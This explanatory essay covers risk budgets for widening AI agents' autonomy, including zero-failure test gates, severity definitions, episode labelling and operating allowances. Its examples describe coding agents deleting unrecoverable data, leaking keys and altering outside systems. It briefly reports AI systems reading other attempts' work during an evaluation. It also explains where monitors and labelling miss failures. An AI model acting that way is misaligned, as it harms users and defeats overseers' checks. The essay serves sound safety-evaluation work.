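# Risk budgets for deploying AI systems: thresholds on high-severity outcomes before wider rollout

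## What a risk budget is and how it differs from a probability estimate

A risk budget is a limit on severe outcomes that a developer sets before giving an AI system more users, tools or autonomy, along with stated consequences for staying within the limit and for exceeding it. Older industries have long used such limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one failure in 114,155 years of flying by a single plane. When the paper was written, no AI developer had explicitly set a comparable limit.

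Suppose a company has built a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read a codebase, edit files and run commands. A person currently approves every change. The company wants to let the agent act without approval and must decide what evidence would be enough to justify that.

Anthropic faced much the same decision with its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent asked for approval before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default purposefully conservative. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who click "approve" so often that they stop looking closely at what they approve. In August 2026, the company made a mode without these prompts the default on several plans. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier instead checks each action and tries to block any that are irreversible,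 destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Enterprise customers kept the old default at first so that their administrators had time to review the change.

According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), approval procedures hold back many agents because they expect a full list of a system's activities before deployment. Risk assessors will not authorise behaviour that they cannot characterise, so the agent stays an experiment, or the company narrows what it may do until it fits the old procedure. Under a risk budget, the assessor instead agrees which results would be intolerable and how many of them to accept in a trial of known size. This is still hard, but it doesn't require listing everything the agent might do.

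### The five parts of a written budget

A budget needs five parts so that two people who check the same test record against it will reach the same verdict. The entries below are illustrative.

| Part | Entry for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Severity definition | The agent deletes data that nobody can restore, exposes a password or key, or alters a system outside its own project |
| Unit of exposure | One stress episode: a complete run on a task chosen to make severe failure more likely than in ordinary use |
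| Permitted number | None in 300 episodes |
| Step it unlocks | The agent may change internal tools without approval; a person still approves changes to customer-facing code |
| Consequence of a breach | Approval stays in place for all code; the developer finds the cause, changes the agent and runs a fresh set of 300 |

A high-severity outcome is any outcome that meets the written definition, and each one counts against the budget. A clean record is a set of episodes with no high-severity outcomes. The expansion gate is the rule for deciding whether the agent moves to the next level of access or autonomy.

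Suppose the agent wipes the customer orders from a production database and a colleague restores them from a backup within the hour. This does not count under the definition in the table. If the developer had written "deletes production data" instead, it would count, and the same agent with the same record would fail. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, concluded that how people define the problem, including how they word key terms, controls many such decisions.

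Numerical severity scales only partly help in setting a risk budget. *Recursive Governance* (2026) grades an agent's potential for harm from 1, for an agent that only looks up information, to 10, for one that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation. The owner of the business line assigns the score and the chief risk officer countersigns it. The score measures the worst the agent could do in a given role. It can guide how strict the budget should be, but someone still has to write down which test events count against the budget.

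The unit of exposure affects how safe a given failure rate sounds. If the coding agent takes 200 actions in a typical episode, one failure in 300 episodes is also one failure in 60,000 actions, which sounds far safer. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) uses the single action as its unit, aviation uses the flight hour, and Campos and colleagues recommend limits per unit of time, such as a year. A limit per unit of calendar time becomes stricter as use of the product grows. If the number of users doubles and the monthly limit stays the same, the agent has to become twice as reliable to remain within it.

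The permitted number does not have to be zero. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) sorts uses of AI into classes and allows a 0.1% rate of undetected failures in the strictest class, which covers uses that the EU AI Act treats as high-risk. The team assigns the class before choosing a model because, according to the paper, this is "a business and legal decision, not a technical one". Engineers can work out what monitoring a 0.1% limit would require, but other people in the company, and arguably people outside it, should also help decide whether customers should have to bear that rate.

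An agent with a clean record can be given more autonomy without removing human approval altogether. *Recursive Governance* has a five-point scale of autonomy that runs from human approval of every action, through daily review of the agent's logs, to no review of individual actions. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a survey of evidence on coding agents, lists human authority over merging code (accepting a change into the shared codebase) as documented practice, and automated merging, even for changes of bounded risk, as experimental. Removing approval altogether is therefore a large step, and a developer could ask for a smaller one.

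A risk budget differs from a target because it sets the consequence of a breach in advance. If nobody has written down what happens after a severe failure, the people who want to release the system will decide after the failure has occurred.

### A decision about what to accept, a belief about what will happen

A risk budget is a decision about how much risk the developer will accept, while a probability estimate is a belief, stated with its uncertainty, about how likely an outcome is. People confuse the two in conversation because both are small numbers attached to bad events.

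Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define probability as a numerical measure of a state of knowledge, as distinct from frequency, which comes from counting the results of repeated trials. They illustrate this with a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons, where a probability of 0.632 is the confidence you would have of drawing number 632 or lower. An engineer who estimates a 2% chance that an agent will destroy a database in its first month is as confident of that outcome as she would be of drawing one of 20 marked coupons from the basket. The estimate doesn't settle whether 2% is acceptable. It might be for an agent that works on disposable copies of the code, but it would be far too high for one with access to a hospital's records. Fischhoff and colleagues wrote that "Acceptable-risk problems are decision problems" and inferred that no single number can express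 acceptable risk for a whole society.

A firm can have a probability estimate without having a risk budget. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a method for forecasting how likely a model is to show some unwanted behaviour at least once across all the queries of a deployment. If each query independently has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, the chance of at least one occurrence in a million queries is 63%. This forecast is valuable, but it doesn't give the developer a rule for deciding whether to release the model.

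The team behind the coding agent could also adopt a limit of "none in 300 episodes" without anyone estimating the true failure rate. Many firms have had neither a limit nor an estimate in writing. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that a company that deploys a system still necessarily accepts some level of risk, such as a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. Campos and colleagues add that developers set their tolerance implicitly through the safeguards they choose, in a form that most outsiders cannot interpret. A developer can also change an unwritten limit without anyone noticing.

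Established risk management separates the risk budget from the probability estimate by setting the budget first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then analyses the risk, and then compares the results with the criteria. *CENTRY* (2026) writes the comparison as R ≤ B, where B is the maximum allowable risk and R is the current estimate, which the method keeps revising using Bayes' theorem (the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence).

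New data should change R but not B. Suppose the coding agent tries to wipe a shared folder in the second week of testing. The engineer rightly raises her estimate from 2% to 10%. If the team also raises the permitted number of test failures from zero to one because this incident was "not that bad", it has adjusted the limit to fit the result, and the limit can no longer stop the rollout. Koessler and colleagues count protection against such motivated reasoning among the main arguments for setting limits in advance. They are discussing limits on estimated risk, but the argument applies at least as well to limits on the number of test failures.

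A budget can change between trials. Kaplan and Garrick argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because people accept a risk for the benefits that come with it, and only if they cannot get the same benefits more safely. If a safer tool becomes available, or the agent moves to work where mistakes do more harm, the developer has good reason to write a new budget for the next trial. Fischhoff and colleagues recommend separating facts from values but warn that a clean split is often impossible, because beliefs shape values and values shape which facts people look for. A team that already thinks its agent is safe may write a lenient definition of severity in good faith, which is one reason to have someone outside the team sign it.

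A gate can also open while the estimate remains very uncertain. After 300 clean episodes the rule lets the coding agent proceed, although the record is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly one in a hundred. One engineer may believe the rate is close to that and another may believe it is one in a million, and both beliefs are consistent with the evidence. Kaplan and Garrick would have each engineer draw a curve over all the possible frequencies to show the uncertainty that a single number leaves out.

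A risk budget can also block a rollout after the estimated risk has fallen. In episode 212, the agent destroys a folder. The developer traces the accident to a badly configured tool and removes the tool, and everyone now thinks the agent is safer than before the test began. The rollout is still blocked, and the developer has to run another 300 episodes, possibly for nothing. In exchange, nobody has to judge how good the explanation is as a release date approaches.

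### Expected harm and tail events

The usual way to squeeze a risk into one figure is to multiply the probability of an outcome by its severity. The product is the expected harm, the average loss per episode over the long run. Take two versions of the coding agent:

- Version A causes a $1,000 clean-up in one episode out of 100.
- Version B causes a $1,000,000 loss in one episode out of 100,000.

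Both versions have an expected harm of $10 per episode, but few companies would be indifferent between them. Version A's failures are a nuisance that the developer can see, price and fix. Version B's failure is a tail event, meaning that it is rare and much more harmful than ordinary failures, and it could put a small customer out of business.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the formula for this reason. They wrote that risk is "probability and consequence" rather than probability times consequence, and that a full account lists each scenario with its own likelihood and damage. Campos and colleagues, by contrast, prefer to express tolerance as probability times severity per unit of time. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the Campos template (less than X% chance of $Y million in damage per year) keeps the two numbers separate and so avoids the averaging.

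Finance has direct measures of tail risk, and *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) applies two of them to AI agents. Value-at-risk is the loss that a chosen share of episodes will not exceed. At 99.9%, it is $1,000 for version A and zero for version B, whose disasters are too rare to affect it. Conditional value-at-risk is the average loss within the worst remaining share, here the worst 0.1% of episodes. It is $1,000 for version A and $10,000 for version B, so this measure does identify B as more dangerous. But computing it requires knowing how often the disaster happens, which the developer usually does not know.

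A budget on high-severity outcomes avoids averaging, so a thousand good episodes cannot offset one destroyed database. But it doesn't make rare failures easier to observe. Version B would complete 300 ordinary episodes without a failure about 99.7% of the time.

### Two uses of the term

The budgets described so far are checked before rollout, but other writers use the term for an allowance that a system uses up while it operates. In *Insuring Every Action*, the agent starts with a reserve. Software prices each action that has side effects relative to a safe default, and allows the action only if the price fits within the remaining reserve. Otherwise, the system downgrades the action, escalates it or records a failure. *CENTRY* also monitors its budget continuously, and divides the total among datasets, hardware and models.

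*Evaluation Blindness* instead tracks the share of a budget used, calculated as severity-weighted failures per 1,000 requests divided by the permitted rate. With a limit of one per 1,000, six weighted failures in 10,000 requests use 60% of the budget. Because this is a rate, another 10,000 requests without a failure would lower it to 30%, whereas good behavior alone does not refill a reserve. Operators of online services use a similar idea, called an error budget.

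The coding agent could have both a gate and an allowance. The gate would determine whether the agent can start working without human approval, and the allowance would determine when approval is required again. They suit different failures because an allowance accepts some failures as normal, which makes it a poor fit for failures as severe as wiping a database.

Proposals for AI differ mainly in what they limit. A limit can apply to the number of severe outcomes in testing or to the total risk a system may incur in operation. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds, which limit the estimated likelihood and severity of harm, ideal in theory, but they judge present estimates too unreliable to settle decisions. Leading developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger required safeguards. Some also use a safety case, a structured argument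 from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Whichever limit a developer picks, it remains disputed how much a clean record proves about rare disasters, whether tests represent real deployment, and how quickly the evidence justifies giving systems more autonomy.

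## The case for a fixed rule: no high-severity outcomes in a set number of stress episodes

Under the simplest risk budget, the developer runs the agent through a set number of stress episodes and expands access only if none ends in a high-severity outcome. Nobody has to forecast how customers will use the agent or estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. An outsider with the rule, the severity definition and the test records can check the decision by looking for any episode that ended in a high-severity outcome.

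The rule is also hard to reinterpret once the results are in. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a threshold that moves afterwards is only "an explanation for a decision already made". A zero limit leaves less room for this than an average does. If an agent needs an average score of 95%, someone can change the average by reweighting the tasks or dropping one as unfair. Under a zero limit, they would have to argue that destroying a database, for example, doesn't meet the definition of a high-severity outcome.

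A rule that allows no high-severity outcomes can stop a system that does well on average. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) had language models write control programs for a simulated two-armed robot. Their preregistered gate required 95% success and no safety aborts (automatic stops after an unsafe motion) in 100 episodes. On the hardest task, the programs succeeded in 78 to 95 of 100 episodes, so the best met the success target. None passed the gate, because each had 3 to 16 aborts.

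A company can allow no severe failures while tolerating some lesser ones. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and testing business agents, allows a threshold such as 95% for ordinary rules. For rules about safety, authority and when not to act, it requires every test case to succeed in each of three to five repeated runs. Repeated runs expose some unreliability that a single run would usually miss. An agent that follows a rule 98% of the time has a 2% chance of failing a single run of a case, but about a 10% chance of failing at least one of five.

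### From bullets to surgery

Zero-failure rules come from acceptance sampling, a branch of industrial quality control. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* traces its early use to the US military's testing of bullets in the Second World War. Testing used up the bullets, so the military could not test them all, but shipping them untested would have risked malfunctions in battle. Harold Dodge, who helped to popularise the method, reasoned that an inspector should test a random sample from each batch and use the result to accept or reject the whole batch. According to NIST, the main purpose is to decide whether the batch is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality. Similarly, a risk budget is used to decide whether an AI system is acceptable for wider rollout, not to estimate its probability of failure.

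A sampling plan specifies the batch (or lot) size, the sample size and the acceptance number, which is the largest number of defects the sample can contain for the batch to pass. The textbook *Statistical Quality Control* criticizes plans that set this number to zero without any statistical analysis, saying that their designers often acted "under the illusion that if the sample is perfect, the lot will be perfect".

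Many of those plans also sampled a fixed percentage of each batch. Suppose 4% of items are defective and the inspector samples 10%. A zero-defect rule then accepts 81% of batches of 50 but fewer than 2% of batches of 1,000, because the sample grows from 5 items to 100. The protection depends almost entirely on the absolute size of the sample. Testing the coding agent on "1% of expected monthly tasks" would therefore be a poor rule. A trial of 300 episodes is equally strict about the failure rate whether the agent goes on to do 10,000 tasks or 10 million, although the same failure rate would cause far more accidents over 10 million tasks.

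Zero limits remained in use despite the criticism once designers chose the sample size with care. In 1996, the US Department of Defense issued MIL-STD-1916 to move suppliers from inspecting against an acceptable defect level to preventing defects. SQC Online's *MIL-STD-1916 Calculator (Acceptance on Zero)* implements the standard's plans for counted defects, all of which have an acceptance number of zero. The standards body ASTM maintains a civilian version, which it last updated in 2024.

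Doctors used the same arithmetic to interpret clean records they already had. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983), in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, gave them the rule of three. If none of n patients has suffered an event, one can be 95% confident that its rate is at most 3/n. One of their examples, which *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) also discusses, is a contrast agent for medical scans with no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule gives an upper limit of 1.8%.

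In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper limits on the risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch and colleagues called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend a technique as the method of choice based on a single such series.

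### The arithmetic of a clean record

Let p be the true chance that an episode ends in a high-severity outcome. The chance that one episode is clean is 1 − p. If the episodes are independent, the chance that all n are clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A high failure rate makes a clean record unlikely. The upper confidence bound is the highest rate that the record doesn't rule out, and at 95% confidence it is the value of p that solves

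(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n is about 3/p and p is about 3/n. With 300 clean episodes, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. (The exact figure is 0.994%, and 299 episodes would be enough for a bound of 1%.)

The 95% describes the test procedure. If the agent's true rate of high-severity outcomes were 1% or higher, at most about one trial in 20 would finish without one. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that this agent's true rate is below 1%. That probability would depend on what someone believed about the agent before the trial.

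*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a cautious upper bound may backfire when people use it in later decisions. It favors stating all the available information openly and working with the full range of uncertainty. The warning matters if somebody reuses the 1% as a forecast. For version B of the coding agent, with its rare $1,000,000 losses, a manager who did this would get an expected harm of $10,000 per episode instead of $10. The objection has less force against the gate itself, which doesn't require anyone to believe the rate is 1%.

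A written budget should state its confidence level, since published bounds use different ones. For zero aborts in 100 episodes, Bai and colleagues give an upper limit of 3.6%, which corresponds to 97.5% confidence, while the rule of three gives 3% at 95% confidence. At 97.5% confidence, 300 clean episodes give a bound of 1.2% instead of 1%.

The formula also assumes that episodes are independent, which is easy to violate by accident. Suppose a team runs each of 60 tasks five times and all 300 runs are clean. If the agent's failures depend entirely on the task, the team has evidence about only 60 tasks, and the bound is about 5%. Repeating a known task helps find unreliable behaviour on it but is a poor substitute for testing new tasks.

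Readers often can't apply the formula to developers' reports. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results published by AI developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic's counted challenges, with 30 attempts at each, and a report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these denominators can be used directly as the number of independent trials. A "0%" reported without a denominator may be rounded, so it may not mean zero events.

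### What the gate lets through

*Statistical Quality Control* evaluates a sampling plan by its operating characteristic curve, which shows the chance of acceptance at each true defect rate. The table shows the coding agent's chance of acceptance at different true failure rates under the zero rule and under rules that permit one or two failures, each with just enough episodes to keep the bound at about 1%.

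| True rate of high-severity outcomes | Passes "none in 300" | Passes "at most one in 473" | Passes "at most two in 628" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 in 300 | 37% | 53% | 65% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The zero rule reliably stops an agent that fails once in 100 episodes. An agent that fails once in 1,000 episodes still passes about three times out of four, and that failure rate may be far too high for wide deployment. A developer that needs to bound the failure rate at 1 in 1,000 has to run about 3,000 episodes without a failure.

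The larger trials in the table reject the worst agent just as often as the smaller ones do, and reject the better agents less often. Quality engineers call the chance of accepting a bad batch the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. The zero rule has a 26% chance of rejecting an agent that fails once in 1,000 episodes. Allowing two failures cuts this to 3% but requires more than twice as many episodes. To have a 95% chance of passing the zero rule, a developer needs an agent that fails no more than about once in 5,850 episodes, so the rule gives developers a reason to build agents much safer than the bound.

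The larger trials look better statistically, but a rule of "at most one in 473" commits the developer in advance to releasing an agent even if it destroys a database during testing. This is reasonable for a failure that a customer could live with. When a failure of the highest severity occurs, though, somebody can usually find and remove the cause, and there's little reason to release the agent before trying.

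### Retesting until the agent passes

A developer can defeat the zero rule by repeating the trial. An agent that fails in 1% of episodes has a 4.9% chance of passing a single 300-episode trial, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten (1 − (1 − 0.049)¹⁰). If the team stops each trial at the first failure and immediately starts another, it will need about 1,940 episodes on average to get 300 in a row without a failure.

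A team can do this in good faith, for example by rerunning a trial because the test server crashed, or by rewording an instruction and starting again. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) analyses a related problem, in which a system repeatedly generates and checks an answer and releases it as soon as the check looks good enough. Even if each check has only a tiny chance of being misleadingly favourable, the risk accumulates over many checks.

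Repairs made in good faith raise the same difficulty. After a failure, the developer changes the agent and tests the new version, but if the change did nothing, the new trial only gives the same agent another chance to pass by luck. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) studies AI systems that carry out statistical analyses and keep producing new versions of themselves. If every proposed version is slightly worse than the limit and each is checked at a fixed 95% or even 99.5% confidence, the chance that at least one gets through grows with each new version. The paper also shows that adding a second test whenever the first fails can push the overall error rate above 5%, even though each test's own error rate stays close to 5%.

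Fixing the number of episodes beforehand stops a team from ending the trial at a convenient moment. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) prove guarantees for all-zero test records that hold only if the evaluator chooses the counts and the acceptance rule before seeing responses. If the evaluator chooses either one later, the new rule needs its own calculation.

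The episodes also have to be new to the agent and its developers. Bai and colleagues drew their exam scenes only after freezing the robot's program. They had reason to be careful, because the AI systems that wrote the programs read the work of other attempts when nothing prevented it. A task that once caused a failure is still useful as a regression test, which checks that an old fault has not returned, and *Agentic Behavior Engineering* adds to its set of these tests without removing any. But such a task shouldn't count towards the next 300 episodes, because the developer has already tuned the agent to pass it.

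Even with fresh tasks, each further attempt should be harder to pass than the last. An agent with a 1% failure rate has a 4.9% chance of passing a first trial of 300 episodes, a 2.4% chance of passing a second of 370, and a 1.2% chance of passing a third of 440. Its chance of passing at least one of the three is about 8%, compared with 14% for three trials of 300. *MIL-STD-1916* sets a similar rule for military suppliers. After long periods of trouble, the government may stop accepting a product until the supplier removes the causes, and sampling then restarts at a tightened level.

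A sequential test is more flexible, because the tester may look at the results after every episode. One version begins with an evidence score of 1 and works as follows:

- A clean episode multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. This is how much likelier a clean episode is from an agent that fails once in 1,000 than from one that fails once in 100.
- A high-severity outcome multiplies the score by 0.001/0.01, which is 0.1.
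- The agent passes if the score reaches 20.

An agent with a failure rate of 1% or more has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching a score of 20, however long the trial lasts. An agent that never fails needs 332 episodes to reach that score, instead of 300, because the tester can check the results during the trial. An agent that fails once needs 587. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses more elaborate methods from the same family to bound the total probability of behaviours that testing has not yet revealed. Its bounds hold whenever the tester stops. A new version of the agent would still start again from a score of 1, so the developer would still need to limit or penalise repeated attempts.

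### Why the budget has to count precursors

Testers have to count something other than the outcomes people most want to prevent. *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a proposal under which the US government could block a model's release only if it posed a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. A stress episode will not cause harm on that scale unless the test goes badly wrong, because it runs in a sandbox (an isolated copy of a computer system) with no real patients or depositors.

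The size of a loss also depends on things outside the agent's control. The same careless command might expose the key to an empty test server or the key to a hospital's records. If the tester waited to see the damage before judging, many of the verdicts would depend on luck.

The budget therefore has to count precursors, which are actions that would plausibly have led to serious harm if the setting had been real or a safeguard had been absent. (How well precursors in tests predict harm in deployment is a separate question.) Past accidents help a team list these precursors. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of how to insure agents, draws on published software post-mortems, including one by GitLab from 2017, that describe mistaken commands, failed rollbacks, lost data, degraded services and outages that spread from one system to another. The study links these failures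 to the write, delete, execute, deploy and database operations in an agent's records. A team could go through these operations and identify the worst plausible mistake for each.

The result is a severity ladder. This one is for the coding agent.

| Level | Definition | Example | Effect on the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | In the sandbox, the agent destroys data that nobody can restore, exposes a password or key, or alters a system outside its project | It deletes a database and the backups | Counts as a high-severity outcome |
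| Precursor | The agent carries out or attempts an action that would cause such harm, and only a safeguard, another person or luck prevents it | It sends a command to delete the database, and the sandbox blocks it | Counts as a high-severity outcome |
| Near miss | The agent prepares such an action but stops or corrects itself before attempting it | It writes a delete command for the wrong folder, notices and cancels it | Does not count, but four or more in a trial lead to a review |

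The ladder's middle level changes the result for the agent that wiped the customer orders, which a colleague then restored from a backup. The episode is a precursor, and it counts because the agent did nothing to ensure that the backup existed.

Near misses are better left out of the count. An agent that catches its own mistake is doing what the developer wants, and counting these catches against it could favour agents whose records show less of their checking. A cluster of near misses is still a reason to look more closely. The threshold of four is a judgement, and another team could justify a different number.

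### A specimen budget for the coding agent

The following budget governs one step, from human approval of every change to unsupervised changes to internal tools.

| Clause | Rule |
|---|---|
| System under test | One frozen version of the model, instructions, tools and permissions. Any change to these creates a new version. |
| Episodes | 300 different tasks, one run each. A separate test team draws them at random, after the freeze, from a pool that the developers have not seen. |
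| Limit | No harms and no precursors. The reported result is the upper bound at 95% confidence, which is 1% for a clean record. |
| Void runs | A run is void only if the test environment fails before the agent's first action. The test team lists every void run and replaces it with a new task. |
| Labelling | Software compares the sandbox before and after each run and flags suspicious actions. Two reviewers independently read every flagged record and 30 unflagged ones that the test team picks at random. They do not know the running total. |
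| Disputed cases | If the reviewers disagree, a third person from outside the development team decides within five working days. If that person cannot decide, the episode counts as severe. |
| Unfinished trial | No verdict. Human approval stays in place. |
| Step on passing | The agent may change internal tools without approval. A person still approves changes to customer-facing code. |
| Breach | The trial ends and approval stays in place for all code. The developer finds the cause and submits a new version, which faces 370 new tasks. A third version faces 440. After a third failure, the developer must propose a smaller step. |
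| Publication | The developer publishes the rule before the first episode, and afterwards the result of every trial, including those that failed. |

Several of these clauses stop developers from getting around the arithmetic. Without the clause on void runs, a team could discard an embarrassing episode as a technical fault. The publication clause is needed because outsiders might otherwise see one clean record and never learn that it was the third attempt. The test team is separate because a public rule gives developers a motive to choose tasks the agent will do well on.

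The clause on unfinished trials follows *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents that has three possible verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. In one example, an agent that needs a success rate of 85% succeeds in 45 of 50 trials, or 90%. The verdict is inconclusive because the true rate could still be as low as 79%. At the same observed rate over 200 trials, the agent passes. Similarly, if the coding agent's trial runs out of money after 180 clean episodes, the upper bound on its rate of high-severity outcomes is about 1.7%, and the developer has neither passed nor breached the budget.

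Reviewers should not know the running total. By the 290th episode, the launch may be days away and a single "severe" label would set the developer back weeks, which could make reviewers reluctant to apply it. Counting undecided cases as severe makes the developer bear the consequences of doubt, and the developer is best placed to reduce that doubt by giving the agent clearer logs and narrower permissions.

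### Deciding whether an episode was severe

Checking that no episode had a high-severity outcome is easy once every episode is labelled, but labelling them can be the hardest part of the trial. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, describe the oracle problem, the difficulty of deciding whether a program behaved correctly. It is especially acute for agents because the same request can have many acceptable answers and routes to them. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* addresses part of this problem by grading whether the agent gathered the required evidence, respected its limits and reached an acceptable outcome. An unusual route is a failure only if the rules require a strict order of steps.

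Severe mistakes may also leave no trace in the final result. Suppose the coding agent fixes its assigned bug and all the tests pass, but along the way it copies a database password into a log file that the whole company can read. According to Huo and colleagues, many failures are visible only in the trajectory, the full record of the agent's reasoning, actions and observations. On a long task, this record can exceed 100,000 tokens (word fragments), most of them irrelevant to any given failure. Three hundred such records would total over 30 million tokens, too many for two reviewers to read carefully.

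Software therefore has to do the first pass, and it can make mistakes. *E-valuator* (2025), a method for judging agents' runs while they are in progress, distinguishes false alarms, where a sound run is flagged, from missed detections, where a bad run is not. It mainly controls false alarms, but missed detections are more dangerous for a risk budget. If the labelling process misses half of all severe outcomes, 300 apparently clean episodes put the upper bound on the true rate at 2% instead of 1%, and an agent that fails once in 100 episodes passes 22% of the time instead of 4.9%.

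False alarms can also ruin the trial. If the software wrongly flagged one sound episode in 200 and every flag counted, a perfect agent would pass 300 episodes only 22% of the time. The specimen budget therefore requires a human to review each flag before it can count as a breach. With that review, the software can have a fairly high false-alarm rate, as long as the reviewers have time to read what it flags.

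The test team can measure how many severe outcomes its labelling misses. It could plant fake passwords in the sandbox and later search for them in logs and outgoing messages. It could also add 20 records with known severe outcomes to those being labelled. If the whole process catches all 20, the zero-failure arithmetic applies again: at 95% confidence, it misses no more than about 14% of severe outcomes like those. Allowing for that miss rate raises the bound on the agent's failure rate from 1% to about 1.2%. The overall confidence is somewhat lower because either bound could be wrong. Planted records are only informative if they are as subtle as real failures, and obvious ones are easier to invent.

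People will still disagree about some cases after reading the whole record. For example, the agent might print a password in a private chat with an engineer who already knows it, or delete a folder of temporary files that the system rebuilds within the hour. A developer can settle the cases it foresees by adding examples to the severity definition, and the outside adjudicator can settle the others. Each ruling should then go into the written definition for the next trial, not the current one.

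## The case for an allowance that is spent while the system runs

An agent that does enough work will eventually fail. One that has a severe failure once in 1,000 tasks will probably pass a trial that permits none in 300 episodes, but at 10,000 tasks a month it will have about ten a month. The developer therefore needs an operating allowance, which sets how much failure to permit in a given period and what to stop when the agent has used it up.

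An allowance also accounts for events that a trial before rollout can't cover, such as the developer updating the model, customers finding new uses for it, or fifty agents reacting to the same piece of news. Failures count against the allowance whatever caused them.

### Google's error budget

Operators of online services have worked this way for years. They set a service-level objective, for example that a service should be available 99.9% of the time, and the remaining 0.1% is the error budget. Over 30 days, this budget allows about 43 minutes of downtime. If the operator counts requests instead, a service that receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them.

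*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out Google's sample rules for a mobile game whose developers release new server code every day. If the game has exceeded its budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases, except security fixes and fixes for the most urgent bugs, until the service is back within its objective. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a postmortem (a written analysis of what went wrong) with at least one top-priority repair. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation or what the policy requires.

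What the developers must do during a freeze depends on its cause. They have to work on reliability if their own bug or procedural error used up the budget, but may keep building features if the cause was a company-wide network fault. They also have to work on reliability if they find that mislabelled errors had hidden a breach, and this rule removes one reason to label errors too leniently.

Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, recommend a rolling window, in which an outage stops counting after 30 days. If the budget instead resets on the first of each month, an overspend on day 1 freezes releases for the whole month, while one on day 28 may have almost no effect. But even with a rolling window, an outage that uses the entire budget in one day leads to a month-long freeze, which the three engineers concede may be unacceptable in practice. If developers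 keep writing features during the freeze, the changes pile up and tend to break things when released together.

For these reasons, Hilton and colleagues treat a freeze as a last resort. They also describe a "silver bullet", a limited right for product managers to release a critical feature during a freeze. Using one counts as a failure and requires its own postmortem.

The game can stay online during a freeze on changes because changes are the main danger, and Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of Google's outages to them. An agent can do damage in its ordinary work, so the allowance has to limit the agent's actions. It also helps to deduct an action from the allowance before it happens, since it may be impossible to reverse a payment or restore a deleted backup afterwards.

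### Charging for an action before it happens

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes a shared account for a fleet of agents. In the paper's example, a company has fifty purchasing agents that may each place orders of up to $50,000, and it will accept at most $250,000 of total exposure in a trading day. A supplier's price alert then leads all fifty to buy at once. Each order passes its own check, but together the orders far exceed the daily limit.

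For each order, software outside the agents' control deducts from the irreversibility budget the loss that could remain after cancellations and refunds. The deduction is the 95th percentile of that loss, which is 52% of the order's value in Mohammadi's simulation. It is based on an audited description of each tool, so an agent cannot declare its own purchase refundable. If the software doesn't recognise an action, it applies the largest deduction among the types that the action could be.

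An order goes ahead only if the charge fits within the remaining budgets of the agent, its workflow and the company. Otherwise the software refuses the order or refers it to a person, who can approve it from a separate, recorded exception account. The company's $250,000 might run down like this:

| Event | Charge | Budget left |
|---|---|---|
| Agents place $300,000 of routine orders | $156,000 | $94,000 |
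| One agent orders $50,000 of parts | $26,000 | $68,000 |
| The agent cancels that order in time for a full refund | −$26,000 | $94,000 |
| After a price alert, three agents order $50,000 each | $78,000 | $16,000 |
| A fourth agent tries to order $50,000 | $26,000 (refused) | $16,000 |
| A fifth agent orders $20,000 | $10,400 | $5,600 |
| A manager approves the fourth agent's order as an exception | $26,000 (separate account) | $5,600 |

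Excluding the exception, the agents have placed $470,000 of orders. In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of an order on average, so the expected loss is $117,500. Charging for a bad outcome instead of an average one therefore leaves more than half the limit unused.

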